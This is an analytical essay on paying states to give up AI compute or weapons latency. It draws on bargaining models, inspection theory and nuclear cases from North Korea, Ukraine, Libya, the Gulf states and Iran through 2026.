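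Harstad extends his forest model to several buyers and finds that extra buyers make the forest more likely to be cut. Each buyer hopes that another will pay, so the owner has to threaten to cut sooner to make any of them willing to pay. With the values used earlier (50 from cutting, a price of 80 and a loss of 120 for each buyer), and with both sides free to act at any moment, the owner cuts the forest 55% of the time with one buyer. That rises to 69% with two buyers and approaches 76% as the number grows. He also finds that an arrangement in which any buyer might pay is unstable and tends to collapse into one where a single buyer pays and the others don't. In a leasing market, the one who pays is the buyer with the most to lose.

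KEDO's record fits this fairly well. The State Department told the Senate that 22 countries and the European Union had contributed $52 million for fuel oil by mid-1998, against about $120 million from the United States, and called the response disappointing. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones 1999), testimony for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reports that a year later the United States was still providing 64% of the contributions available for fuel oil. Deliveries in the first three years had been irregular because KEDO often lacked money. NS Energy reported that when Japan and South Korea could not agree on how to share the cost of the oil, the United States offered to pay the $47 million needed to complete a year's shipment.

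By contrast, two rounds of talks on dividing the cost of the $4.6 billion reactor project ended without agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Nuclear Deal at Risk, U.S. Fears*. In the later settlement, South Korea, which arguably had the most to fear from a war, took on 70%. The United States made no specific financial commitment, the Arms Control Association reported. Japan agreed to cover 30% for two years and 22% after that, leaving a gap for unnamed others to fill. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that other countries had filled it, so free riding did not cause that part of the deal to fail.

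Negotiation alone may not solve the problem, because parties can choose not to take part. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a truly voluntary bargain, each party first decides whether to take part, and only those who do then negotiate. Outcomes in their model range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even tiny bargaining costs undermine the efficient outcome. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give examples in which bargaining is inefficient even without such costs, because some parties profit by staying out and negotiating access later.

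Two results give more reason for optimism. The economist Okada shows that if the parties reopen talks whenever someone has stayed out, there is an efficient outcome in which everyone joins at once. Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game as an experiment and found that free riding did less damage than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. But the players in the experiment, unlike governments, didn't have to defend the payment to a legislature.

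Conditional pledges can make each contribution decisive. If each of the two rivals promises 11.0 on condition that the other does the same, neither can get the benefit by waiting for the other to pay, and each gains about 16.5. Congress tried something similar with a $10 million "challenge grant" to KEDO, which it would release once other countries had given a similar amount. Having fewer payers also helps, because two governments could divide the bill for a third country's renunciation more easily than twenty could. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with an executive council of just the United States and China, though that provision doesn't specify who would compensate whom.

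A renouncing state may be able to gain from having more than one payer. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) was motivated by the case of Ukraine, which collected money from both Washington and Moscow for giving up the missiles it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Suppose a state's model weights are worth 30 to each of two neighbours, and each would lose 60 if the other got them. An auction would raise 90, because each neighbour would pay 30 to have the weights and another 60 to keep them from the other. But the state can collect 120 without selling the weights, by charging each neighbour 60 and threatening to sell to the other if it refuses.

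Under this scheme, neither neighbour can wait for the other to pay. If both agreed to refuse, each would be tempted to break the agreement and buy the weights cheaply. The scheme depends on the seller being able to commit to its threat and having only one indivisible object to sell, but a state can copy model weights and sell them twice. A state that openly threatened to arm its rival's worst enemy might also provoke an air strike rather than receive a payment.

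## Why the two sides value the same retained capacity differently

In the running example so far, the two governments both put the chance of a breakout at 25%, know the state's breakout time, and expect the rival to pay what it promises. Real governments would disagree about all three.

If the two sides agree, the state should sell a twelve-month capacity, because it is worth 22.0 to the state and the rival would pay up to 54.9 to remove it. Disagreement between them can strengthen or reverse that conclusion, depending on what they disagree about.

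### Trust in the state's intentions

Governments tend to trust themselves more than their rivals trust them. Suppose the renouncing state thinks there is a 5% chance it will ever attempt a breakout, while the rival thinks the chance is 40%. A twelve-month capacity is then worth 4.4 to the state, which needs 95.6 in compensation to sign. The rival expects to lose 87.8 from the same capacity and offers at most 67.2, so the deal fails.

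The two sides can still agree on full removal, because it leaves no latency for them to value differently. The state needs 100 in compensation, as before, and the rival will pay up to 155. With these beliefs, a deal is possible at any breakout time longer than about 20 months.

This distrust makes latency worth selling. A state with no plans to break out loses little by giving up the means, and its rival is rid of a threat it greatly fears. The rival would lose 400 from a successful breakout and the state would gain 160, so the state would do better to keep its latency only if it thought a breakout at least 2.5 times as likely as the rival did. That could happen if its leaders privately expected the deal to collapse, though they would be unlikely to tell the rival.

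How much the rival worries also depends on who holds the capacity. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, notes that Germany's membership in the uranium enrichment consortium URENCO causes little alarm, while Iran's enrichment alarmed many governments. Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, attributes the difference partly to Iran being closer to a bomb and partly to its conduct in the Middle East. An ally might therefore keep chips that an adversary would have to sell.

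He also argues that nobody can remove all latency, because the know-how remains. But a state that needed five years to break out would be close enough to having none for the example. Even with the 5% and 40% estimates, it would ask for 99.6 and the rival would offer up to 147.0.

### Insurance against non-payment

The state has its own reason for distrust, because the rival may stop paying. As in Spaniel's model, retained latency gives the rival a reason to keep paying, whereas a state that has given up all its capacity can only protest. Libya, Ukraine and the US exit from the Iran deal would come up early in any negotiation.

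Suppose the state expects to receive 90% of what the rival promises if the state keeps a twelve-month capacity, 80% if it keeps a twenty-four-month capacity and 60% if it keeps none. The rival expects to pay in full. To get the same expected payment as before, the state must ask the rival to promise more.

| Breakout time | Share the state expects | Promise it needs | Rival's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
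| 12 months | 90% | 86.7 | 100.1 |
| 24 months | 80% | 109.9 | 124.9 |
| No latency | 60% | 166.7 | 155 |

Full removal now fails, and both packages with latency survive. This source of disagreement makes latency worth keeping.

The problem comes more from the difference in expectations than from the risk of default itself. If the rival also expected to pay only 60% of what it promised, a promise of 166.7 would cost it 100 on average, and it would willingly sign. A rival that sincerely means to pay in full, but can't prove it, expects to pay all 166.7 and finds the price too high.

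The idea that capacity can enforce a bargain dates from the start of nuclear diplomacy. Ford recalls the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The report conceded that no international guard could stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil. Other countries would be protected by having similar plants within their borders, so that a seizure would not leave them at a disadvantage. Ford doubts that this would be stable in a world without nuclear weapons, but he thinks the report was right to rely on deterrence.

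If both kinds of distrust are present, none of the three packages works. The state would need promises of 106.2, 122.0 and 166.7, and the rival would offer at most 67.2, 106.8 and 155. Full removal is the easiest to rescue, because the state would only have to expect to receive 65% of the promised money instead of 60%, which a deposit with a third party might achieve. The twelve-month package would require persuading the rival to lower its estimate of the chance of a breakout from 40% to 22%.

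### Hidden capacity and revealing inspections

The state knows its own breakout time better than the rival does. Suppose the true figure is twenty-four months and the state needs at least 88.0 in compensation. A rival that knew this would pay up to 124.9. But if the rival can't rule out a hidden stock of chips that would allow a breakout in six months, and it plans for the worst, it will offer at most 80.9. The two sides then miss a deal with a joint gain of 36.9. The state can't solve this by stating its true breakout time, because a state with hidden chips would make the same claim.

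The same problem arises when removal can't be verified. A state that has given up everything needs 100, but a rival that still fears a six-month capacity will offer only 80.9. Hidden information therefore makes latency worth selling if inspectors can confirm its removal. Otherwise, the state may do better to keep a declared capacity that inspectors can count.

How easily inspectors can verify compliance with a treaty depends on the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies a theory of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The relevant factors are how easily an outsider can tell those uses apart and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is also widely used, a closer look exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

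Rockets and satellites show the effect of the first property. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from well-known open pads. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

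In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Those talks failed, as did two later rounds.

Nuclear technology also looks much the same in civilian and military use, but it has few uses. Inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps to explain why so many governments let them in. AI has many more uses, and inspecting it would reveal more about a country's other military capabilities. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they make an exception for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, and no economy yet depends on the result.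 They also propose keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors would see less. They concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would weaken their case.

Their argument works better for a ban on frontier projects than for limits on latency. The chips a renouncing state keeps would be in ordinary civilian use. An inspector assessing how quickly the state could resume would have to examine the widespread, dual-purpose computing that governments are least willing to show.

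In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a bargaining model to study this problem. One state may arm in secret, and the other can monitor it more or less closely. Monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating, but it mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

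In their model, if monitoring revealed only whether a side was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. So the fear of cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, and the explanation has to include what else inspectors would learn.

As in Gan's model, a state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring, so latency raises the minimum required without making inspections any safer. A state that sold some of its chips could offer less intrusive inspections, which is another reason to sell.

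Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until just before the 2003 war. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he slept in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign of guilt. A renouncing state that kept inspectors out of a military data centre would probably meet the same suspicion, even if it had nothing prohibited inside.

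Inspections can also reveal weakness. In the early 1930s the British government resisted them partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A renouncing state that relied on latency as insurance would have a similar reason for secrecy. If inspectors found that its engineers had left and its chips were obsolete, its threat to resume development would be much less credible.

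Better inspection methods can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same access to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without recording the design of permitted ones. A device that confirmed the size of a training run without revealing the model would do the same for AI.

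Katzke and Futerman think verification need not be close to perfect, because they expect a race to superintelligence to be disastrous even for the winner. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better to hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Retained capacity would hardly matter between two governments that believed this, since neither would want to use it first. In the running example, by contrast, a successful breakout is the best outcome for the state. Which assumption fits depends on how dangerous leaders think the technology is, and the two governments may also disagree about that.

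### Neighbours with fears of their own

Latency aimed at one country is visible to others. Ford hopes that Japan's tons of separated plutonium, along with its longer-range strike weapons, make Xi Jinping more cautious about aggression in the region. He thinks this is better than Japan having either no latency or the bomb, but China would presumably value the plutonium differently.

Suppose a twelve-month capacity also protects the renouncing state from a hostile neighbour, and that this protection is worth 40. The capacity is then worth 62.0 to the state, more than the 54.9 the rival would pay to remove it, so the state keeps it. If the rival also guaranteed the state's protection, and the state thought the guarantee protected it as well as the capacity does, a payment of 22.0 would again be enough for the state to give up the capacity.

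A bargain that benefits both parties can harm a country outside it. If a second neighbour loses 30 because the state keeps its latency, that loss is about four times the 7.1 that the two parties gain by leaving the capacity in place. If that neighbour could contribute to the payment, it and the rival would together pay up to 84.9, and the state would sell. The countries most alarmed by a state's latency should therefore help pay.

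It isn't always clear whom a state is guarding against. Investigators after the 2003 war concluded that Saddam had resisted inspections partly to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. If so, his attempt to deter Iran helped to bring on an invasion by another enemy. Coe and Vaynman think the investigators were mistaken and that he was protecting himself from a coup, which would mean that even a country with no interest in deterrence can look as if it is hiding something.

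### Time horizons, civilian use and prestige

The two governments may also discount the future at different rates. Suppose the deal could break down only in ten years, and that the amounts of 22.0 and 54.9 apply at that date. A state that discounts the future at 10% a year would value its latency at 8.5 today, while a rival that discounts at 3% would pay up to 40.8 to remove it. An impatient state should sell, although its later governments may regret the price.

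The result reverses if the rival is impatient. A rival that discounts at 20%, perhaps because its leaders don't expect to be in office for long, would pay only 8.9, while a patient state that discounts at 3% would want at least 16.3 and so would keep its capacity. A rival government facing an election could easily leave a danger to its successor.

Civilian use gives the state a reason to keep chips that is unrelated to breakout. If the chips behind a twelve-month capacity also did ordinary work worth 35, the state would want 57.0 to part with them, slightly more than the rival would pay. But the state doesn't necessarily need chips on its own soil to do that work. If it could rent computing abroad that gave it 30 of the 35, it would accept 27.0 for the chips at home. Before the two sides conclude that latency is worth keeping for civilian reasons, they should check whether the state can get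 the same service from computing that it can't turn to a frontier project.

Prestige is harder to replace. A government may want a national AI laboratory for much the same reasons that it wants a space programme, and a rival gains nothing by taking that satisfaction away. If the prestige comes from a laboratory that does permitted research, the state can keep it with little harm to anyone's security. Compromise is more difficult when the prestige comes from the forbidden capacity itself, or from a right to that capacity. Ford complains that Iran has promoted the idea of a treaty right to enrich uranium and that other countries have come to accept it. He thinks conceding the right makes latency worse everywhere, since every other country can then claim it too. For the same reason, a rival might tolerate one state keeping its chips but refuse to recognise a right to them.

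### Loss aversion

People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Economists measure this gap as the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay for the same good. The ratio averages about 3.3 across many kinds of goods. It is about 6 for environmental goods and between 1.6 and 1.9 for health care. It tends to be smaller for ordinary private goods and for people with experience trading them.

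A gap of this size would change the outcome in the running example. Suppose the state would pay 22.0 for permission to keep a twelve-month capacity, but demands 3.3 times as much, about 72, to give up one it already has. If the agreement starts by allowing latency, the rival's 54.9 is too little to buy out the capacity, so the state keeps it. If the agreement starts by banning latency, the state's 22.0 is too little to buy an exemption, so it must give the capacity up. The starting point therefore determines whether the state keeps the capacity, whereas under the Coase theorem it would affect only who pays. The state refuses to sell only when the ratio is above 2.5, so at the health-care ratio it would still sell.

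The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh on average 1.955 times as much as gains. A smaller analysis with stricter criteria estimated the ratio at 1.31.

However, loss aversion may not drive the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. In four representative surveys of 4,000 American adults, Chapman, Dean and colleagues, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found the familiar gap for lotteries but little sign that it was related to people's loss aversion. There is also little basis for assuming that the gap would be larger for a treaty than for a lottery. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) notes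 that the standard theory gives no structural reason for the gap to vary with the size of the transaction.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to governments. They negotiate routinely and employ people to calculate what things are worth, which should shrink the gap between what one side will pay and what the other demands. On the other hand, nobody trades breakout capacity in a market, and the gap is widest for goods of that kind. A simpler cause, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that a government's budget limits what it can pay but not what it can demand.

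The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. It should make countries more reluctant to give up latency, especially those already at the frontier. If a frontier country weighed the loss of its programme at twice the programme's value, it would want 200 for a complete renunciation that is worth only 155 to the rival. A middle power that had never built a frontier model would be forgoing a gain, so it might ask for no more than 100.

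### Showing restraint

Governments can try to narrow these differences by showing that they mean to keep their promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The analysis applies to both parties here, since the rival must believe that the state won't break out, and the state must believe that the rival won't exploit its weakness.

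They sort costly signals into four kinds. A government can tie its hands, so that it is penalised only if it breaks its word. It can sink a cost now, which it bears whatever it does later. It can take on instalments, which continue whatever it does. Or it can accept a reducible cost, which it bears up front but recovers if it keeps its word.

In their model, sunk costs and instalments are poor ways for a state to show that it will keep its promise. A state that secretly plans to break its promise gains even more from being trusted than an honest state does, so it will gladly pay the same amount to look honest. By the time it has the power to act, it has already spent the money, so the expense doesn't affect its choice. Only a cost that depends on its later conduct can affect that choice, and the cost has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. An aggressive state facing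 such a cost will send the same signal as a peaceful one and then keep its word. The rival is therefore safe even though it learns nothing about the state's intentions.

In the running example, a state with a six-month breakout time would sign for 70.4 but needs 83.7 to comply, and the rival will pay no more than 80.9. Burning 13.3 in public would not narrow the gap between the amounts needed for signing and complying, but a deposit of 13.3 that the state forfeits by breaking out would close it. Even if the state expected to lose the deposit one time in four, it would ask for only about 3.3 more to sign, and the deal would still be possible.

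Patell and Guest see two general obstacles. First, AI may change how much a given cost matters. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Second, intentions change when governments change. One president's promise is weak evidence of what the next will do, and having overwhelming power might alter even the same president's aims.

Public promises are weak because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach succeeded, and other countries may be unable to. Private assurances are even weaker, though regular talks give each side new evidence of what the other wants.

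Patell and Guest put more hope in reducible costs, such as assets that a third party holds in escrow. The third party must eventually return money, though, so a patient cheat can wait until then. They suggest instead that a country could house many of its chips abroad and use them remotely as long as it complied, while the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. Chips under someone else's control also add less to a renouncing state's latency. Patell and Guest admit that a sufficiently powerful country might take its assets back by force, and that no government would accept such terms today.

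They also discuss penalties that take effect automatically, for instance by cutting power to a country's important military data centres if it attacks first. The more severe the penalty, the more both sides have to worry about a false alarm, or about an enemy faking one.

A signal can also backfire. If a government announced new rules for AI-derived weapons, others might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

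Partial reassurance can be enough. Patell and Guest point out that adversaries are unsure whether AI will bring decisive power at all, so a modest increase in confidence may be enough to prevent a war. It can also be enough for the two sides to agree on a price. The twelve-month deal failed by a wide margin when the state put the chance of a breakout at 5% and the rival put it at 40%, but it becomes possible once the rival's estimate falls to 27%.

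A renouncing state's most convincing signal may be to give up some of the capacity itself. Destroying chips is a sunk cost, like burning money, but it also lengthens the breakout time and so lowers the compliance price. It also constrains the next government, which would inherit the longer breakout time whatever it thought of the treaty.

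## What nuclear bargains paid for capacity surrendered and capacity kept

Nuclear diplomacy provides the only real record of governments paying others to give up a dangerous capability. Some recipients surrendered nearly everything, while others could have resumed their programs within months, so the record offers a rough test of whether a state that keeps more capacity accepts less compensation. Nuclear breakout time usually means the time a country needs to produce enough uranium or plutonium for one bomb. Turning that material into a usable weapon takes longer.

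### North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a plant that could separate plutonium from the used fuel, and it was building two larger reactors. That spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. American intelligence suspected that North Korea had already separated enough for one or two.

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down the reactor and the separation plant and stopped building the other two reactors. It gave up nothing physical at first, because the rods were sealed in canisters and left in a pool at Yongbyon until work on the first replacement reactor was well advanced. North Korea therefore remained a few months from having plutonium for several bombs, as it had been before the deal. The freeze mainly kept its plutonium production capacity from growing, since the two unfinished reactors could eventually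 have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year.

Under the agreement, North Korea in effect received one price for freezing its reactors, which left its capacity intact, and would have received a much higher one for dismantling them. The yearly fuel oil made up for the electricity that the frozen reactors would have produced. North Korea had to dismantle them only as it received the two new reactors, a project worth $4.6 billion.

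The fuel rods were still in North Korea in October 2002, when the United States accused it of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and by the following summer it was telling American officials that it had reprocessed all the fuel. After eight years of the freeze, North Korea was no further from a bomb than when it began, and it tested one in 2006. The reactors it had been promised were never finished.

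A further deal, in February 2007, came close to pricing each step separately. North Korea would get 50,000 tons of oil for shutting down and sealing Yongbyon, and the equivalent of another 950,000 tons for disabling its existing plants and declaring all its nuclear programmes. American officials wanted restarting the disabled plants to take about a year. North Korea was therefore offered nineteen times as much aid for the deeper step as for the shallow one, although part of that paid for the declaration. It kept its bombs throughout, so the one-year delay applied only to making more plutonium. The talks broke down over verification in late 2008, after North Korea had received most of the oil, and it tested a second bomb the following May.

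### Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. A common estimate was that Ukraine would have needed twelve to eighteen months to gain full control of the weapons, and it would then have struggled to maintain them without Russian help. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia, and the last ones left in June 1996.

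In return, Ukraine got fuel for its nuclear power stations, relief from energy debts and several hundred million dollars in American aid. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia also gave assurances that they would respect its borders. The fuel compensated Ukraine for the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads, which had little to do with their possible security value. The assurances were meant to cover the security value, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

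Ukraine kept its power reactors, its missile engineers and, until 2012, some highly enriched uranium at research institutes. Libya kept little more than a research reactor and some know-how. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up centrifuge equipment and a bomb design that Libya had bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. American aircraft and ships took the most sensitive items to Tennessee. Libya had never enriched any uranium and was probably years from a bomb.

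Libya's compensation was mostly political. The United States lifted its trade sanctions during 2004, restored full diplomatic relations in 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libyan officials came to think this was too little. In November 2009 they refused to let a Russian aircraft collect the country's last highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms in used reactor fuel, and complained to American diplomats about unkept promises. The fuel left a month later. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported the rebels who overthrew and killed Gaddafi.

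Libya and Ukraine are weaker evidence against giving up too much than their reputation as warnings suggests, though North Korea's foreign ministry was already citing Libya in 2011. Neither country surrendered a deterrent it could have used at the time, and Libya might never have built one. Ukraine could perhaps have taken control of its warheads, but only by defying Washington and Moscow when it badly needed help from both. The 2009 incident is better evidence that even tiny amounts of retained material can serve as insurance against non-payment.

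### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates gave up a right it had never used. In a 2009 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with the United States, it made a binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. It had no plants for either, so the deal left its breakout time unchanged at many years.

The agreement gave the Emirates access to American nuclear technology and materials, and made it easier to buy from other suppliers who use American components. The Emirates paid for their own power stations, under a contract of about $20 billion for four South Korean reactors. A clause also lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East a better deal. That makes any later concession harder to grant, because the United States may have to extend it to the Emirates too.

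Saudi Arabia has refused for more than a decade to make the same promise. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, mention talks with the US Energy Secretary about the first of sixteen planned Saudi power reactors, and suggest that the Saudis may have been using American fears of proliferation to get civilian nuclear help. They also report that the Saudis were interested in matching the enrichment capacity the 2015 deal left to Iran. In November 2025 the US and Saudi governments announced that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation, but they did not announce that Saudi Arabia would renounce enrichment.

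Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates make a better comparison than most because they are neighbours and neither had an enrichment plant when it began to negotiate. If Saudi Arabia gets the same access without promising not to enrich, then the Emirates gained only an earlier start from their promise. But Saudi Arabia is much larger, and the United States wants other things from it, including investment and possible recognition of Israel, so it may be offering nuclear access partly in return for those.

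### Iran's year

Negotiators bargained over breakout time most openly in the 2015 agreement with Iran. Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which put it two or three months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. It agreed to keep about 6,100 centrifuges and use at most 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to at most 3.67%. It sent most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor, a possible source of plutonium, with concrete. These steps lengthened the breakout time to about a year.

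The other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions, though the United States kept most of its trade embargo. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of its roughly $100 billion in assets abroad. That money already belonged to Iran, so releasing it cost American taxpayers almost nothing. Iran also regained its oil customers.

Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying, and reimposed American sanctions. Iran waited a year before exceeding the deal's limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and in early 2023 a Pentagon official put its breakout time at about twelve days. Iran's retained centrifuges let it retaliate quickly once it had lost the payments, but retaliation did not restore them.

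### Iran after the strikes

Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that Iran had suffered less for its nuclear path than Iraq and Syria, which both had nuclear plants bombed, and they expected other countries to imitate it. But Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN Security Council's old sanctions returned on 28 September (Davenport 2025, *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed*). The capacity Iran had kept was large enough to alarm its enemies, but it could not produce a weapon quickly enough to deter them from attacking.

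Nobody outside Iran can now estimate its breakout time with much confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to PBS, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Arms Control Association judged in *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) that the 2025 strikes set the programme back and halted enrichment, but that key materials and technology survived. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since the strikes.

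On 26 February 2026 Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it on a scale meant to fuel planned research reactors, according to officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Under the offer, Iran would have accumulated no enriched gas and accepted broad inspections. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days later.

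A memorandum signed on 17 June was supposed to end that war and open sixty days of talks. According to the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the United States promised to end all its sanctions on an agreed schedule, release Iran's frozen funds and develop, with regional partners, a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The memorandum left future enrichment to the final deal.

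The two sides disagreed over how much of this compensation Iran would get before it acted. *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* quoted one American official as saying the Iranians had conceded that "they wouldn't get any money unless they performed". But the deal's text required Washington to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately, and it made the nuclear talks conditional on progress with the waivers, the frozen funds and the lifting of the naval blockade, so some of the compensation would come before any reduction in Iran's latency. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reported that the US Treasury had licensed oil sales until 21 August. Politicians in both American parties criticised the early relief and the vague nuclear commitments.

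The main dispute over enrichment was how long Iran would suspend it. Before the signing, Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace* relayed a CBS News report that Iran would stop enriching for fifteen to twenty years, dismantle its nuclear sites and receive relief in stages as it complied. Trump had earlier demanded a permanent ban, but told an interviewer in June that he would accept a fifteen-year suspension. Iran was willing to accept a shorter one. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the signing.

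The other dispute is about where the uranium goes. In 2015 Iran let most of its stock leave the country. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, now considers a deal on the stockpile feasible only if the material stays in Iran for Tehran to use as it sees fit, according to Europa Press' *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). Iran's security chief took the same position in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

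The amount of enriched uranium that would remain after dilution helps explain why Washington objects. If Iran diluted the 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium to 3.67%, the 2015 maximum, it would have nearly nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The 2015 limit of 300 kilograms of gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, so Iran would have more than forty times as much as that deal allowed. Iran would need working centrifuges and some time to turn this back into bomb material, but a rival that paid for dilution would gain much less breakout time than the word suggests. Diluting the uranium further or sending it abroad would add more time.

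Ravid (2026) reports in *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* that in September the United States offered Iran sanctions relief and frozen funds in exchange for concrete nuclear steps, but the two sides could not agree on who should move first. A senior Iranian official said that Iran sent its own proposal in early November but would discuss it only after Washington met seven demands (AsiaOne, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026).

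By 21 November the talks had stalled. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. Each government wanted protection against the other's future conduct, and neither has yet found a way to provide it.

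### What the statistical studies add

There are few famous bargains to compare, but the political scientists Whitlark and Mehta count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons, seventeen had a weapons programme without obtaining a bomb, and five never had a weapons programme. So nearly two-thirds of the 27 states that sought weapons have not obtained them. Some of those 17 accepted a bargain, but others gave up because of cost, pressure from an ally or a change of government, and Iran's case is unresolved.

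They also found that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity predicted which countries acquire latency, while energy needs generally did not. This affects comparisons of payments, because the countries with the most nuclear capacity to give up also tend to have serious enemies and the means to resist pressure. West Germany, for example, used its capacity to bargain hard with the United States when it renounced nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

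The closest statistical evidence on retained capacity comes from *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones 2016). The paper treats proliferation as reversible and uses a multistate model to estimate how likely a country is to begin pursuing a weapon, acquire one, or reverse course. Latency, the technical capacity to build a weapon, made all three more likely. A country that knows it could restart cheaply loses less by stopping, and a country that already has the technology needs less time and money to go ahead.

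The effect on reversal resembles the fall in the participation price as latency rises, and the effect on pursuit and acquisition resembles the rise in the compliance price. But Mattiacci and Jones explain whether states reverse and don't account for the compensation those states receive, so a latent state could be more willing to stop and still demand more money.

They found a similar split in the effect of the nonproliferation regime, the treaties and institutions that discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. It made states without a programme less likely to start one, but made states with a programme less likely to give it up.

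Compensation in some form seems to help. In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compared the policies that weapon-seeking states faced between 1945 and 2012 by whether a rollback or an acceleration of the programme followed. Offers of lasting cooperation did best at encouraging rollback, and coercion carried the greatest risk of making things worse. Petrovics' explanation is that the target also infers the sender's intentions from the policy. A long-term agreement is reassuring, while an attack gives the target another reason to want a bomb, as Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor did.

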